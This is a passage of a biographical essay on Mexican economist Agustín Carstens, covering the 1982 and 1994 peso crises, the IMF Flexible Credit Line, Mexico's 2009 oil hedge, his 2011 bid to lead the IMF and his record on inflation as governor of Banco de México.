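# Agustín Carstens: career from Banco de México to General Manager of the BIS

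## Education and early career in Mexico's crises of 1982 and 1994

Agustín Carstens, born in Mexico City on 9 June 1958, is a Mexican economist who served as his country's Finance Secretary, governor of its central bank and, until June 2025, General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. He has never worked in the private sector. The dates below, up to 2010, follow the European Central Bank's official biography of him, *Agustín Guillermo Carstens Carstens*.

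- 1980–1999: Banco de México, Mexico's central bank, with a break for study in Chicago
- 1999–2000: executive director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), casting the votes of Mexico, Spain, Central America and Venezuela
- 2000–2003: deputy finance minister of Mexico
- August 2003–October 2006: Deputy Managing Director of the IMF
- December 2006–December 2009: Finance Secretary
- January 2010–November 2017: Governor of Banco de México
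- December 2017–June 2025: General Manager of the BIS

A central bank issues a country's money, influences its interest rates and holds its foreign reserves, which are dollars and other foreign currencies used to pay foreign bills and support the country's own currency. The IMF reviews its member countries' economic management and lends to those that run short of foreign currency, normally in return for policy changes. The BIS is a bank for central banks, and their governors meet there. All three kinds of institution played a part in the crisis that nearly stopped Carstens from going to graduate school.

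When Carstens started work, Mexico had a fixed exchange rate, under which Banco de México promised to exchange pesos for dollars at a set price. It could keep that promise only while it had enough dollars. If prices rise faster at home than abroad while the exchange rate stays fixed, imports become cheaper and exports more expensive, so the country spends more dollars than it earns and borrows the difference. When lenders hesitate, the central bank covers the gap from its reserves. People who see the reserves shrinking have good reason to buy dollars before everyone else does, which drains the reserves faster.

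The central bank can raise interest rates to make pesos worth holding, but the rates needed can be very high. If savers see a one-in-five chance that the peso will lose 30% of its dollar value within a month, peso deposits must pay about 6% extra for that month, which few borrowers can stand for long. Once the bank runs out of dollars, it has to let the peso fall.

### The crisis of 1982

According to *The Mexican Crisis*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, the Mexican public sector's foreign debt grew from $4 billion in 1973 to $43 billion in 1981, as the government borrowed against oil revenues that most forecasters expected to keep rising. Inflation ran above 25% a year, but the government kept the exchange rate fixed. In 1981, US interest rates jumped and the oil price began to fall. The government covered the shortfall with a record $18.3 billion of foreign borrowing, more than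 half of it short-term, which left a large block of repayments due in August 1982.

Carstens watched the 1982 crisis from the foreign exchange desk of Banco de México, which he had joined in 1980. In *Navigating economic challenges*, a speech from his last days at the BIS, he recalled that the trading room did most of its business by telephone and telex (Carstens, 2025).

The peso's peg to the dollar collapsed in stages. On 17 February 1982 the central bank withdrew from the foreign exchange market, and within a week the peso had lost more than 40% of its dollar value. The government then authorised wage increases averaging about 20%, which wiped out much of the devaluation's benefit to exporters. By August foreign banks were refusing to roll over the loans due on Monday the 16th, and Banco de México lacked the reserves to pay them. On the 12th the Finance Secretary, Jesús Silva Herzog, closed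 the exchange markets and told creditors that Mexico could not repay the principal. People with dollar accounts in Mexican banks could withdraw only pesos, at 69.5 to the dollar when the market rate was around 75.

The rescue took a few weeks to arrange. The US government paid $1 billion in advance for oil and guaranteed about another $1 billion in credit for food imports. The United States and a group of central banks working through the BIS each provided $925 million as a bridge to a three-year IMF loan of about $3.75 billion. At the start of September, the Mexican government took harsher measures at home, nationalising the banks and imposing exchange controls. A newspaper report of 4 September, *Experts to explain bank take-over*, described banks shut until the following Monday and weekly-paid workers at risk of going without their wages.

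Carstens had just graduated in economics, with highest honours, from the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), which traditionally trains Mexico's senior civil servants. The University of Chicago had accepted him for a doctorate, and Banco de México was going to pay for it. But Mexico had no reserves and strict controls on foreign currency, so the scholarship looked likely to lapse. His boss in the trading room scraped together $10,000 in cash, and Carstens left with that. Regular payments took six months to resume, Carstens said in *The Innovative Central Banker*, a profile in the IMF's magazine (Adriano, 2025).

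Carstens said the 1982 crisis convinced him that "this macroeconomic madness has to stop" and gave him his purpose. He said this 43 years later, at the end of a successful career, and people often make their early lives sound more purposeful in hindsight. Still, the posts he took after Chicago are consistent with his account.

### Chicago and the return to Banco de México

Carstens finished both Chicago degrees in three years, the MA in 1983 and the PhD in 1985. He had gone there planning to research the exchange market for the peso, which he had just seen break down. Michael Mussa, a specialist in exchange rates who later became the IMF's chief economist, supervised his thesis. In June 2004 Carstens, by then one of the IMF's deputy heads, gave the opening remarks at an IMF conference in Mussa's honour, which the IMF (2005) published with the conference papers.

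Carstens returned to Banco de México and traded foreign exchange again while the country was still in difficulty. Part of his job was to write exchange rates, trading volumes and reserves on a blackboard every half hour. The traders pointed a camera at the blackboard and put a monitor in the governor's office so he could follow the reserves more or less live.

According to his ECB biography, Carstens was Banco de México's international treasurer in 1989 and its treasurer from June 1991 to May 1993, when he managed the reserves and the bank's dealings in the currency and money markets. He was chief of staff in the governor's office from June 1993 to March 1994, then headed economic research until 1999. Some short biographies make him treasurer before he turned thirty in June 1988, but the ECB biography gives fuller dates and is the better source.

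As international treasurer, Carstens represented the central bank in the Brady negotiations, which dealt with the debts left over from 1982. Under the scheme, named after US Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady, commercial banks exchanged old loans for new bonds with a lower face value or a lower interest rate. The banks took a loss but got a claim that Mexico was more likely to honour. Foreign money flowed back into the country from 1990, and its reserves grew.

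Carstens says he also worked on ending exchange controls, developing a domestic market for government debt, privatising the banks and drafting the law that made the central bank autonomous. He describes himself as a member of teams, and it is hard to say how much of any one reform was his.

When Banco de México became autonomous in April 1994, the government could no longer require the bank to lend to it, so the bank could control its own credit and pursue stable prices. A commission of the central bank had set exchange rate policy until 31 March. On 1 April a new Exchange Commission took over, in which the Finance Secretary had the final say. This left the central bank responsible for inflation and the finance ministry in control of the exchange rate, and the two objectives came into conflict before the end of the year.

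### The crisis of 1994

By then the peso moved within a band, which Banco de México had introduced in November 1991, five months after Carstens became treasurer. The bank bought dollars at a floor of 3.0512 new pesos and sold them at a ceiling that rose daily, by 0.0002 new pesos at first and by 0.0004 from October 1992. The rate could float between the two, but the bank was still committed to selling dollars at the ceiling price.

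On 15 February 1994 Banco de México's reserves stood at a record $29.2 billion. That month US interest rates rose, which drew money out of Mexico. On 23 March a gunman killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, the governing party's presidential candidate, and over the next 30 days the bank lost almost $11 billion in reserves. A key interbank interest rate rose from about 11% to 21%. The interior minister's resignation in June cost the bank another $2.5 billion. To keep investors from leaving, the government replaced much of its ordinary peso debt with *tesobonos*, short-term bonds whose value it tied to the dollar. This protected investors from a devaluation, but it meant that any fall in the peso would increase the government's debt in peso terms.

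By 19 December, with rumours of renewed fighting in the southern state of Chiapas, reserves were down to $10.5 billion. The next day the authorities raised the ceiling of the peso's exchange-rate band by about 15%, which set off a run. Gruben (1996), in *Policy Priorities and the Mexican Exchange Rate Crisis* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, recounted that the authorities had presented the move as stabilising and that some outside observers had agreed. On 22 December Mexico let the peso float, and over 1994 as a whole the price of a dollar rose by 71%. The United States organised a $50 billion bailout.

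### The central bank's defence

Economists immediately began arguing over who was to blame, and many blamed Banco de México. In January 1996, Carstens and Francisco Gil Díaz, a deputy governor of the bank, responded at a conference in San Francisco with "Some Hypotheses Related to the Mexican 1994–95 Crisis" (*Algunas hipótesis relacionadas con la crisis 1994-95 en México*). They examined the popular explanations one at a time: an overvalued peso, loose central bank credit, misleading information, election-year spending, too little domestic saving, and excessive borrowing.

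They accepted the critics' figures on overvaluation. Adjusted for the difference in inflation, the peso had risen 39% against the dollar between December 1987 and November 1994, and 33.9% on a broader measure. The starting date makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it was, because the stabilisation plan of December 1987 included a devaluation and part of the later rise only reversed it. Banco de México added that output per worker in manufacturing had grown by 6.7% a year from 1991 to 1994, which it considered enough to keep Mexican exports competitive.

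The charge of loose credit touched the authors' employer most directly, and they had several replies.

1. Every large loss of reserves followed a political shock. None followed an expansion of central bank credit.
2. Outside those short attacks, foreign capital covered the trade and income gap with the rest of the world, and the peso stayed below the ceiling of its band until November 1994.
3. Money was not cheap. After Colosio's murder, interbank interest rates rose to 20 percentage points above Libor, the London benchmark rate, and afterwards stayed at least 10 points above it.
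4. No central bank could have held the band against flows of that size. The defence consumed $25 billion of reserves, and the government had more than $30 billion of tesobonos to back as well.

Gil Díaz and Carstens concluded that, whatever mistakes policymakers had made in running the economy, the real causes of the collapse were a combination of a semi-fixed exchange rate, a surge of short-term foreign capital, and a series of political shocks. In their view, the collapse was largely a run on the currency that could have been avoided, because a floating peso would have given speculators no exchange-rate commitment to attack.

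The first point is the strongest, but it explains only what started each run, and the critics were more concerned with what the bank did next. When a central bank sells dollars, it takes in pesos, which makes pesos scarce, pushes up interest rates and slows the outflow. Banco de México lent the pesos back out, so its credit grew in step with the loss of reserves. The paper's reply was that the alternative was an equal fall in the money supply, for which Mexico was not prepared. That may be right, but it defends a policy choice and doesn't explain why the authorities kept the band for almost nine months after the March attack. The third point is weaker, because savers who fear a devaluation demand high interest to hold pesos, so a wide gap over Libor can reflect distrust as easily as strict policy.

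Other economists agreed that there had been a panic but also blamed policy. Sachs, Tornell and colleagues (1996), in *The Collapse of the Mexican Peso*, agreed that Mexico's underlying condition could not explain so deep a crisis and that the government had not budgeted recklessly, but they said an inadequate response to the shocks of 1994 was one of the causes. Griffith-Jones (1996), in *The Mexican Peso Crisis*, went further, citing an external deficit of nearly 8% of national income, an overvalued currency and lax monetary policy during 1994. Musacchio (2012), in *Mexico's financial crisis of 1994-1995*, stressed foreign lenders' excessive enthusiasm for Mexico before the crisis. Bad loans had also been growing since before the crisis at banks that the state had sold hastily, under one of the reforms on Carstens's list.

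Gil Díaz and Carstens were judging the institution that employed them. Carstens had managed the reserves during the first year and a half of the band, and he worked in the governor's office until the month of Colosio's death. They wrote in their own names, but their position was close to the bank's official one. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but it is a reason to check how they separated causes from excuses. The semi-fixed exchange rate, first on their list of real causes, was itself a policy, and a commission of Banco de México had been in charge of it until the end of March 1994. The following year, they continued their dispute with the economics profession, named in the subtitle, in the book chapter *Pride and prejudice* (Gil Díaz and Carstens, 1997).

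### A new anchor for prices

The float left the head of research with a practical problem. Under the band, the exchange rate had held down inflation because importers and unions knew roughly what a dollar would cost and could use that to guess at future prices. A floating peso gave them no such guide. The replacement was inflation targeting, in which a central bank publishes a goal for inflation and moves interest rates to reach it.

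Carstens helped to devise Mexico's monetary policy framework for the floating peso. In May 1999, *Mexico's Monetary Policy Framework Under a Floating Exchange Rate Regime* (Carstens and Werner, 1999) reviewed more than four years with a floating peso. His co-author, Alejandro Werner, was his former student. In 1994, before the crash, Werner and the economist Rudiger Dornbusch had argued that the peso was overvalued.

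Banco de México formally adopted the full system in 2001, after Carstens had left the bank, and he ran it after returning as governor in 2010. With a floating rate and an inflation target, the bank no longer had to defend an exchange rate against the dollar, but foreign lenders could still leave all at once. Carstens addressed that danger next, by arguing for IMF loans that a country could arrange before a crisis.

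## IMF deputy and Finance Secretary: insuring Mexico before the 2008–09 crisis

Carstens left Banco de México in 1999 to join the IMF's Executive Board, which approves the Fund's loans. In 2000 he returned to Mexico City as deputy to Francisco Gil Díaz, President Vicente Fox's finance minister, with whom he had written about the 1994 crisis. Mexico's banks were still weak from that crisis, and Adriano credits Carstens with pushing through regulations to strengthen them. By August 2003 he was back in Washington as one of the IMF's three deputy managing directors, overseeing its work with more than 70 countries.

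### The case for lending before a crisis

The IMF normally lent to countries already in trouble, and it paid out in instalments as long as the government kept to the agreed conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit. Carstens wanted the Fund to also let countries with sound finances arrange a loan in advance, which they could draw without policy conditions if a shock from abroad hit them.

The argument is that withdrawals in a run prompt more withdrawals, as they had in Mexico in 1994. If investors know that the central bank can draw on tens of billions of dollars more, they have less reason to rush out, and the country may never need the money. A loan that takes weeks to negotiate comes too late to prevent a run. Conditions also do little good when the trouble started in another country and the borrower has no bad policy to correct.

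The Fund had reasons to hesitate, because it lends its members' money and uses conditions and instalments to protect itself if a borrower changes course. Without them, it has to trust a government with a good record to keep behaving well, even though a large credit line makes it safer for that government to take risks. Carstens told Adriano that the idea was "a jump that took a very long time for the institution to buy into".

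Potential borrowers were wary too. Investors read a request to the IMF as a sign of weakness, so a healthy country that asked for insurance risked starting the run it wanted to prevent. A country that qualified one year but not the next might be worse off than if it had never applied. When Carstens left the Fund in October 2006 to join Felipe Calderón, Mexico's president-elect, the IMF still had no such loan.

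### The first Flexible Credit Line

The global financial crisis led the Fund to change its position. On 24 March 2009 it created the Flexible Credit Line (FCL), and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, invited strong economies to apply. Calderón announced Mexico's interest on 31 March, and Strauss-Kahn welcomed it the next day in a statement from the IMF (2009). Carstens, now Finance Secretary and in London for the G20 summit, said the line would "bullet proof" Mexico, according to domain-b's *Mexico seeks $47 billion credit line from the IMF* (2009).

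On 17 April the Executive Board approved a one-year arrangement of 31.5 billion special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, or about $47 billion. The IMF (2009) called this the largest financial arrangement in its history. It was ten times Mexico's quota, the subscription that each member pays into the Fund, and equal to almost half of Banco de México's net international assets, which stood at $99.9 billion at the end of 2009. Mexico also had a $30 billion swap line with the US Federal Reserve, which let it exchange pesos for dollars and reverse the trade later.

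Under an FCL, the IMF judges a country only on its record. Mexico qualified because it had low inflation, falling public debt, a modest external deficit and well-capitalised banks, backed by an inflation target, a floating peso and a legal framework for the budget. After approval, it could draw the money at any time, without instalments or policy targets. The IMF (2009) confirmed in October that Mexico still qualified. The Fund charges a commitment fee on money it holds ready, which for an arrangement of this size was roughly a quarter of one per cent a year, or more than $100 million.

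Mexico did not draw on the line. The IMF renewed it in March 2010 at about $48 billion (IMF, 2010). In 2019 Mexico's finance ministry said the country had never used the money, as LatinNews reported in *IMF approves new US$61bn credit line for Mexico*.

It is harder to show that the line calmed investors. The extra interest that Mexico's government paid on its dollar bonds fell from 3.76 percentage points in December 2008 to 1.64 a year later, a drop of 56%. But the average for emerging economies fell from 6.90 points to 2.74, or 60%, and most of those countries had no FCL. Mexico may have benefited more from the recovery in world markets than from the credit line.

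In the IMF's magazine, Adriano presents the FCL as the result of Carstens's early work on precautionary lending. But in a Mexican newspaper at the time, Carstens compared the old IMF to an emergency room doctor and credited the change to pressure from Mexico and several other countries. By 2009 he was no longer an IMF official, and his most visible contribution was being the first finance minister willing to sign up.

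### The oil hedge for 2009

The other insurance policy covered the government's income. Oil supplied 37% of public revenue in 2008, and Congress had to approve each year's spending without knowing what the oil would sell for. In July 2008, when Mexican crude averaged $122 a barrel, the finance ministry began buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a set price. Its traders placed orders with Barclays, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank at prices from $66.50 to $87, according to Energy Voice. Carstens announced the purchase on 13 November, when oil prices were already falling fast.

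The budget office of Mexico's lower house (CEFP) set out the terms of the oil hedge in *Cobertura contra el Riesgo de una Reducción en el Precio Promedio* (2008). The options guaranteed an average of $70 a barrel on 330 million barrels and cost $1.5 billion, or about $4.55 a barrel. If the average price for the year was below $70, the banks would pay Mexico the difference on every barrel. If it was higher, Mexico would sell its oil at the market price and lose only the premium. The hedge would make money if oil averaged less than about $65.45.

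| Average price per barrel | Payout | Gain after the premium | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 or more | nothing | –$1.5bn | the guaranteed price |
| $57.44 | $4.1bn | $2.6bn | average for calendar 2009 |
| $54.59 | $5.1bn | $3.6bn | implied by the actual payout |
| $41.05 | $9.6bn | $8.1bn | implied by the ministry's valuation in late 2008 |

*Mexico to enjoy $8bn windfall from oil bet* (Financial Times, September 2009) reported an expected gain of $8 billion. The final payout was $5.085 billion, according to a later ministry statement reported by Noticieros en Línea (2015). After the premium, Mexico gained about $3.6 billion, less than half of what the newspaper had reported. The $8 billion figure may have come from the ministry's late-2008 valuation, which was very close to that amount after subtracting the premium. Oil prices recovered during 2009, and each extra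 dollar on the average price reduced the payout by $330 million.

The payout was still almost $1 billion more than the calendar-year price implies. *Panorama Económico*, from the finance ministry of the state of Oaxaca, gives that price as $57.44. A likely explanation is that the hedge used a different averaging period. The government's 2015 hedge ran from December to November. If the 2009 hedge did too, it included December 2008, when Mexican crude averaged about $35, and left out December 2009. That difference alone would explain the gap if crude averaged around $69 in December 2009.

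The Financial Times was generous in calling Carstens the "architect of the hedging strategy". Ma and Valencia (2024), in *Welfare gains from market insurance*, date the programme in its present form to 2001, when he was deputy finance minister, and note that Mexico had used similar instruments as early as 1990. By CEFP's count, Carstens's ministry roughly doubled government spending on hedges, from 7.1 billion pesos in 2007 to 15.5 billion in 2008. It also published what it had bought, for the first time since 2001.

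One good year does not prove that hedging pays. For 2010, Carstens insured 230 million barrels at $57 a barrel for just over $1 billion, according to *Mexico hedges oil price at $57 in 2010*, a report on his New York press briefing. That hedge paid nothing. Ma and Valencia put the average cost of hedging at 0.1% of national income a year, and the payouts of 2009, 2015, 2016 and 2020 at 1.6% in total. On those rounded figures, Mexico spent slightly more on two decades of hedging than it received, as one would expect of insurance.

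The larger benefit may lie in cheaper borrowing. Ma and Valencia built a model of a government that can default on its debts, fitted it to Mexican data and ran it with and without the options. With the options, lenders charged 0.19 percentage points less, because a fall in the oil price was less likely to end in default. The total gain was equivalent to a permanent 0.44% rise in consumption, and about nine-tenths of it came from lower borrowing costs. Ma and Valencia assumed that the banks sold the options at a fair price, but found that only a sizeable mark-up would wipe out the benefit. A finance minister still has to defend the premium in years when the options pay out nothing. In *To Hedge or to Self-insure*, Valencia suggested that this is why so few countries hedge, since a legislator from a district without oil might prefer to spend the money on schools.

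### Budgets, taxes and pensions

Carstens said that moving from the central bank to the finance ministry was like going from golf to rugby. Calderón's party had no majority in Congress, so every budget needed opposition votes, and Carstens won approval for four. Alejandro Werner, his former student and by then his deputy at the ministry, told Adriano that he "turned out to be an excellent politician". Werner was unlikely to be neutral, but the budget approvals support his assessment.

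The 2007 pension reform put new federal employees into individual retirement accounts and let existing employees choose between an account and a modified version of the old scheme. The main tax reform was the IETU, a flat-rate business tax with few deductions that set a minimum alongside income tax. The ministry defended it as a way to limit avoidance, because a firm could deduct a payment only if the recipient owed tax on it.

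The IETU, a new business tax, did little to reduce the government's dependence on oil. It raised 46.6 billion pesos in 2008, less than 4% of non-oil tax revenue. The excise on petrol and diesel becomes a subsidy when the government holds pump prices below cost. It lost 217.6 billion pesos in 2008, more than four times what the IETU raised, according to the ministry's accounts in *Información de Finanzas Públicas y Deuda Pública* (2009).

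### The recession of 2009

In its 2008 pre-budget document, the finance ministry forecast growth of 4.0% for 2009 (SHCP, 2008). By the time of the budget, the forecast was 1.8%. Output then fell year on year by 7.9% in the first quarter of 2009, 10.1% in the second and 6.2% in the third, as CEFP reported in *Análisis a los Informes sobre la Situación Económica, las Finanzas Públicas* (2010). The ministry's preliminary figure was a 6.8% fall for the whole year. A US embassy cable of November 2009, *Congress Approves Most 2010 Revenue Legislation*, published by Scoop, described the expected contraction as the worst since the early 1930s.

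Most of the shock came through trade. American demand for Mexican cars and electronics collapsed, and Mexico's total exports fell by 21% in 2009. The H1N1 flu outbreak that spring made things worse, and Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Banco de México, put its cost at 0.5% of national income.

Tax revenue fell by 11.5% after inflation and oil revenue by 21.4%. Even so, the government raised its spending by 2.2% in real terms and let the deficit grow from almost nothing to 2.3% of national income. The hedge brought in more than 60 billion pesos, about two-fifths of the shortfall in oil revenue against the budget.

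The put options protected Mexico against a fall in the price of oil, but not against its declining production. When the ministry drew up its tax proposals for 2010, it faced a revenue gap of about 374 billion pesos, and CEFP recorded that the government attributed 219 billion of this to declining production. Carstens therefore asked for higher taxes during a deep recession. In May, Ortiz had already called new taxes a bad idea on the front page of the newspaper La Jornada (2009). Congress passed most of the package by early November, but Fitch cut Mexico's credit rating from BBB+ to BBB that month, and Standard & Poor's moved to the same grade in December.

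Some of the criticism went too far. In May 2009 the rating agency Moody's said that Mexico's anti-crisis measures had failed and that the country was "condemned" to a longer recession than the United States, La Jornada (2009) reported. But both economies were growing again by the third quarter, when Mexico's output rose 2.9% from the previous quarter.

### The "little cold"

Mexicans remember Carstens in these years for saying, before the recession, that the American crisis would be "un catarrito", a little cold, for Mexico. La Jornada (2008) reported the remark on its front page on 12 February 2008, seven months before the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On 1 March he predicted a "small slowdown". He had been even more confident a year earlier, when La Jornada (2007) quoted him as saying that the economy was armoured against shocks from abroad and had detached from the US cycle.

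In the English version given in Future Challenges' *Mexico and the 2008 Financial Crisis, from Flu to Pneumonia*, Carstens expected "a simple flu rather than a pneumonia". That wording helps his defenders because it compares the crisis with earlier ones, in which trouble in the United States had brought down Mexico's currency and banks. Mexico did not default as it had in 1982 or need a bailout like that of 1994–95. Carstens was more careful with public money than with his forecasts. Adriano credits his conservative budgets with keeping the country financially healthy when the crisis hit, and within five months of the remark his ministry was buying protection against a fall in oil prices.

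But the claim that Mexico had detached itself from the US cycle was wrong, and it was the one that mattered most to people whose jobs depended on exports. The credit line and the hedge protected the government's access to dollars and part of its revenue, but they could not replace American customers. Only the hedge paid out, and the payout came to about 0.5% of national income in a year when output fell by 6.8%.

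## Governor of Banco de México and candidate to lead the IMF, 2010–2017

Guillermo Ortiz had run Banco de México since 1998, and his second six-year term was due to finish at the end of 2009. Inflation had fallen from 15.3% to as low as 2.9% under him, and he was popular on Wall Street but not with President Calderón. In 1999 Calderón, then leader of the National Action Party (PAN), had made Ortiz's resignation a condition for supporting a law on the banking crisis, and Ortiz had refused. In 2008 Calderón complained that interest rates were too high, and a few weeks later the central bank raised them. Lange reported in *Carstens Says Willing to Head Mexico Central Bank* (2009) that investors would probably see Ortiz's removal as damaging to the bank's independence.

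Calderón nominated Carstens on 9 December. The law protected a governor in office, because the president could not dismiss him and his term ran past the next presidential election. But Carstens came straight from the cabinet, and at the press conference he said that fighting inflation left room for more coordination with the government on "broader goals". The US Embassy in Mexico's cable *Bank Governor Appointment Sparks Cabinet Reshuffle* (2009) recorded both analysts' concern about this and Carstens's reply that the governor had only one of five votes on the bank's board.

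The left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution said Carstens had made the economic crisis worse, and one senator from the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) called his nomination bad news because the cabinet would lose a strong minister, according to The News' *Carstens to Head Central Bank of Mexico* (2009). On 15 December the Senate approved him by 81 votes to 19. Only left-wing senators voted against him, LatinNews reported in *Third quarter blip* (2009).

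The bank's later decisions give little support to the fear that Carstens would do Calderón's bidding. Its policy rate, the short-term rate it uses to influence other interest rates, was 4.5% when Carstens took over. The bank did not cut it until March 2013, three months after Calderón left office.

### The 2011 contest for the IMF

Carstens had been governor for 16 months when Dominique Strauss-Kahn resigned as head of the IMF in May 2011, after his arrest in New York on sexual assault charges, which he denied and prosecutors later dropped. Under an unwritten agreement, a European had always led the IMF and an American the World Bank. Carstens called this a "regretful tradition" and entered the race against Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister. The Executive Board rejected a third candidate, Stanley Fischer of the Bank of Israel, who at 67 was over the age limit. On 13 June the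 IMF (2011) announced a shortlist of two and said it aimed to choose by the end of the month.

In *Statement by Agustín Carstens to IMF Executive Board* (2011), delivered on 21 June, Carstens named four weaknesses in the Fund and proposed remedies for each.

He began with governance, arguing that countries will take painful advice only from an institution they consider impartial, and that the Fund's voting shares no longer matched its members' weight in the world economy. He wanted an objective formula for quotas, with regular automatic adjustments and less weight for overrepresented regions. He also wanted emerging economies to have more seats on the Board and more posts among staff and management, and the Fund to choose its managing director without regard to nationality.

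Carstens said the Fund had "failed profoundly" to anticipate the 2008 crisis, in part because it reviewed rich countries more lightly than others. Governments that faced no hard questions lost interest in the reviews, and staff became less willing to challenge accepted opinion. He asked for more reviewers, especially financial experts, and for a Board that would tolerate staff who took risks in their judgements. He also wanted the Fund to stop assuming that emerging markets were the most vulnerable economies.

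For crises that happened anyway, he wanted larger quotas, so that the Fund had more to lend, and more credit lines arranged in advance. As a rule of thumb, he said the Fund should lend, in large amounts if necessary, to a country that can pay its debts but has run short of cash. A country that can never repay its debt should renegotiate with its creditors early, because another loan would only add to what it owes. Carstens admitted that many cases fall in between and that refusing a loan also does harm.

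This was the most practical part of his programme, and Mexico's history supported it. After the country defaulted in 1982, its creditors took most of a decade to accept losses in the Brady deal. The Fund lent to Greece in 2010 without requiring a restructuring, but Greece's private creditors still took heavy losses in 2012.

The last weakness was policy coordination between governments. Carstens wanted to bring the work of the G20, the group of large economies, into the Fund's governance. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC) consists of ministers and governors who advise the Fund on policy, and he also wanted to turn its "quasi-ceremonial" meetings into real discussions.

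### Borrowers, votes and Lagarde's victory

Carstens's main objection to another European head of the IMF was that the Fund's borrowers could come to dominate it. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were all borrowing from the Fund, and European countries held about 30% of the votes. Carstens told VOA News that Lagarde would say she was working for the Fund and not for the European Union, but that she, unlike him, would have to prove it. Lagarde did have a conflict of interest, because she had helped to set up Europe's bailout funds. Carstens had a potential conflict too, since Mexico held a large but unused IMF credit line.

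Lagarde replied that being European should count neither for nor against her. Her supporters could say that Europe's debts were the Fund's most urgent business and that she already knew the people and the rescue funds involved. Sabina Dewan of the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, agreed that merit, not nationality, should decide, and thought Lagarde was the capable and ready candidate. Lagarde would also be the first woman in the post. But Trevor Williams, an economist at Lloyds Bank, said her appointment might look like one more French succession under the old deal with Washington.

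The distribution of votes favored Lagarde. Europe backed her from the start, and the United States, with about 16% of the votes, had never opposed Europe's choice. Together they had about 46%. If the Americans followed custom, Carstens needed nearly every other member, and Egypt and Indonesia already backed Lagarde. He had the support of 12 Latin American countries, but not of Brazil or Argentina, which had the most votes in the region. Canada and Australia also backed him, according to the Jamaica Observer. "It's difficult, but not impossible," he said in an Associated Press interview carried in the Jamaica Gleaner's *IMF shortlists two for top job, Mexico expects tough fight* (2011).

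Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa at first strongly opposed another European managing director. But after Lagarde toured their capitals, Brazil, Russia, India and China came to support her. They reportedly saw her as their best chance of gaining votes and influence in the Fund, according to *Christine Lagarde Wins IMF Managing Director Post* (Mungcal, 2011). Guido Mantega, Brazil's finance minister, said his country supported Lagarde because she had promised to raise the profile of emerging markets, and he urged her to keep that promise.

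This was a reasonable calculation for each of them. Lagarde was likely to win with or without their votes, so a government that supported her early could ask for something in return, while one that stayed with Carstens would get nothing unless almost all the others stayed too. Carstens offered them the larger reform, but he needed the consent of the countries that would lose votes under it. The other emerging economies also had no particular reason to treat a Mexican as their representative.

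The Board chose Lagarde by consensus on 28 June. Carstens wished her well and repeated his call for governance reform in *Statement by Agustín Carstens* (2011). Adriano calls the selection the most competitive the Fund had held until then, and the first with a shortlist, but says Lagarde "still won easily enough".

### Inflation and interest rates

Carstens had an inflation target of 3%, plus or minus one percentage point. In his first speech as governor, in January 2010, he forecast that higher taxes and fuel prices would push inflation to between 4.25% and 4.75% by the end of the year, and that it would fall to 3% by the end of 2011, according to the US Embassy in Mexico's *New Central Bank Governor On the Economy and Monetary Policy* (2010). He also planned to build up the reserves and gradually give up the IMF's Flexible Credit Line. The credit line instead grew from $47 billion to about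 $88 billion by 2017.

| | Annual inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, end of 2009 | 3.86% (November) | 4.5% |
| Inflation low, December 2015 | 2.13% | 3%, then 3.25% from mid-month |
| After the US election, December 2016 | 3.36% | 5.75% |
| Departure, autumn 2017 | 6.35% (September) | 7% |

Inflation was still 4.08% in December 2014, just above the target range, according to official figures compiled by CEFP. It then fell almost every month for a year. The bank had by then cut its policy rate to a record low of 3%. In September 2015 the Senate voted to give Carstens a second term, though El Universal (2015) noted that growth was sluggish and the peso was losing value.

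In *Agustin Carstens announces his departure from Banxico* (2016), Casillas, Paredes and colleagues at Banorte, a Mexican bank, counted the record-low inflation among his main achievements. They also praised him for publishing the minutes of the board's interest rate meetings, which let outsiders follow its reasoning. But Banco de México deserved only part of the credit for the low inflation, which CEFP's *Comentarios al Informe Trimestral Octubre* (2016) attributed partly to cheaper inputs that many industries use and partly to slack in the economy.

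### How a falling peso raises prices

A weaker peso makes imports more expensive. Around the US election of November 2016, the price of a dollar rose from about 18.65 pesos to about 22, so an imported part costing $100 went from 1,865 pesos to 2,200, an increase of 18%. If imports made up a fifth of what households bought and shops passed on the whole increase, the average price level would rise by 3.6%. Annual inflation would jump, then drop back a year later, even though prices stayed at their new level.

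The central bank can do little about that first jump. But workers may then ask for higher wages to make up for it, and firms with no imported inputs may raise their prices because other firms have. Economists call these second-round effects, and they can turn a single jump into lasting inflation. They are less likely when people trust the bank to bring inflation back to target. According to a later speech from the BIS, inflation targeting reduced the share of exchange rate movements that passed through to Mexican prices.

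The peso had been falling long before the election. In the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Agustín Carstens, Governor of the Bank of Mexico* (2017), Carstens divided the decline into three periods.

Starting in late 2014, the price of oil fell from above $100 a barrel to $40. The bank let the peso fall too, because a weaker currency helped other exporters make up for Mexico's lost oil income. Around the end of 2015, oil fell as low as $18 just as the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which drew investors back to dollars. The bank then started raising rates too. The third period began in mid-2016, when investors feared that Donald Trump would win the US presidency and restrict trade with Mexico, which sends most of its exports to the United States.

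In December 2015 the bank raised its rate by a quarter of a point, its first rise in seven years. The board added half a point at an extraordinary meeting on 17 February 2016. The bank said this did not start a series of rises, according to Banorte's *Banxico's QIR* (2016). Five more half-point rises followed within a year, three of them after the election, and then three rises of a quarter of a point. By 22 June 2017 the rate was 7%, the highest since 2009, according to LatinNews' *Tracking Trends* (2017).

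Besides raising rates, the bank offered non-deliverable forwards, contracts that fix an exchange rate for a future date and settle only the difference between that rate and the market rate. Firms with dollar debts could use them to protect themselves against a further fall in the peso without buying dollars immediately. The bank settled the contracts in pesos, so it spent no reserves on them. In 1994, it had spent $25 billion of its reserves trying to keep the peso within a fixed band.

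By 20 April 2017 the peso was back at about 18.70 to the dollar. Carstens partly credited the wide gap between Mexican and US interest rates, but he also thought that the market had overreacted to the election and that talks with Washington were going well. It is hard to say how far the peso would have recovered without the rate rises.

### Were the rate rises well timed?

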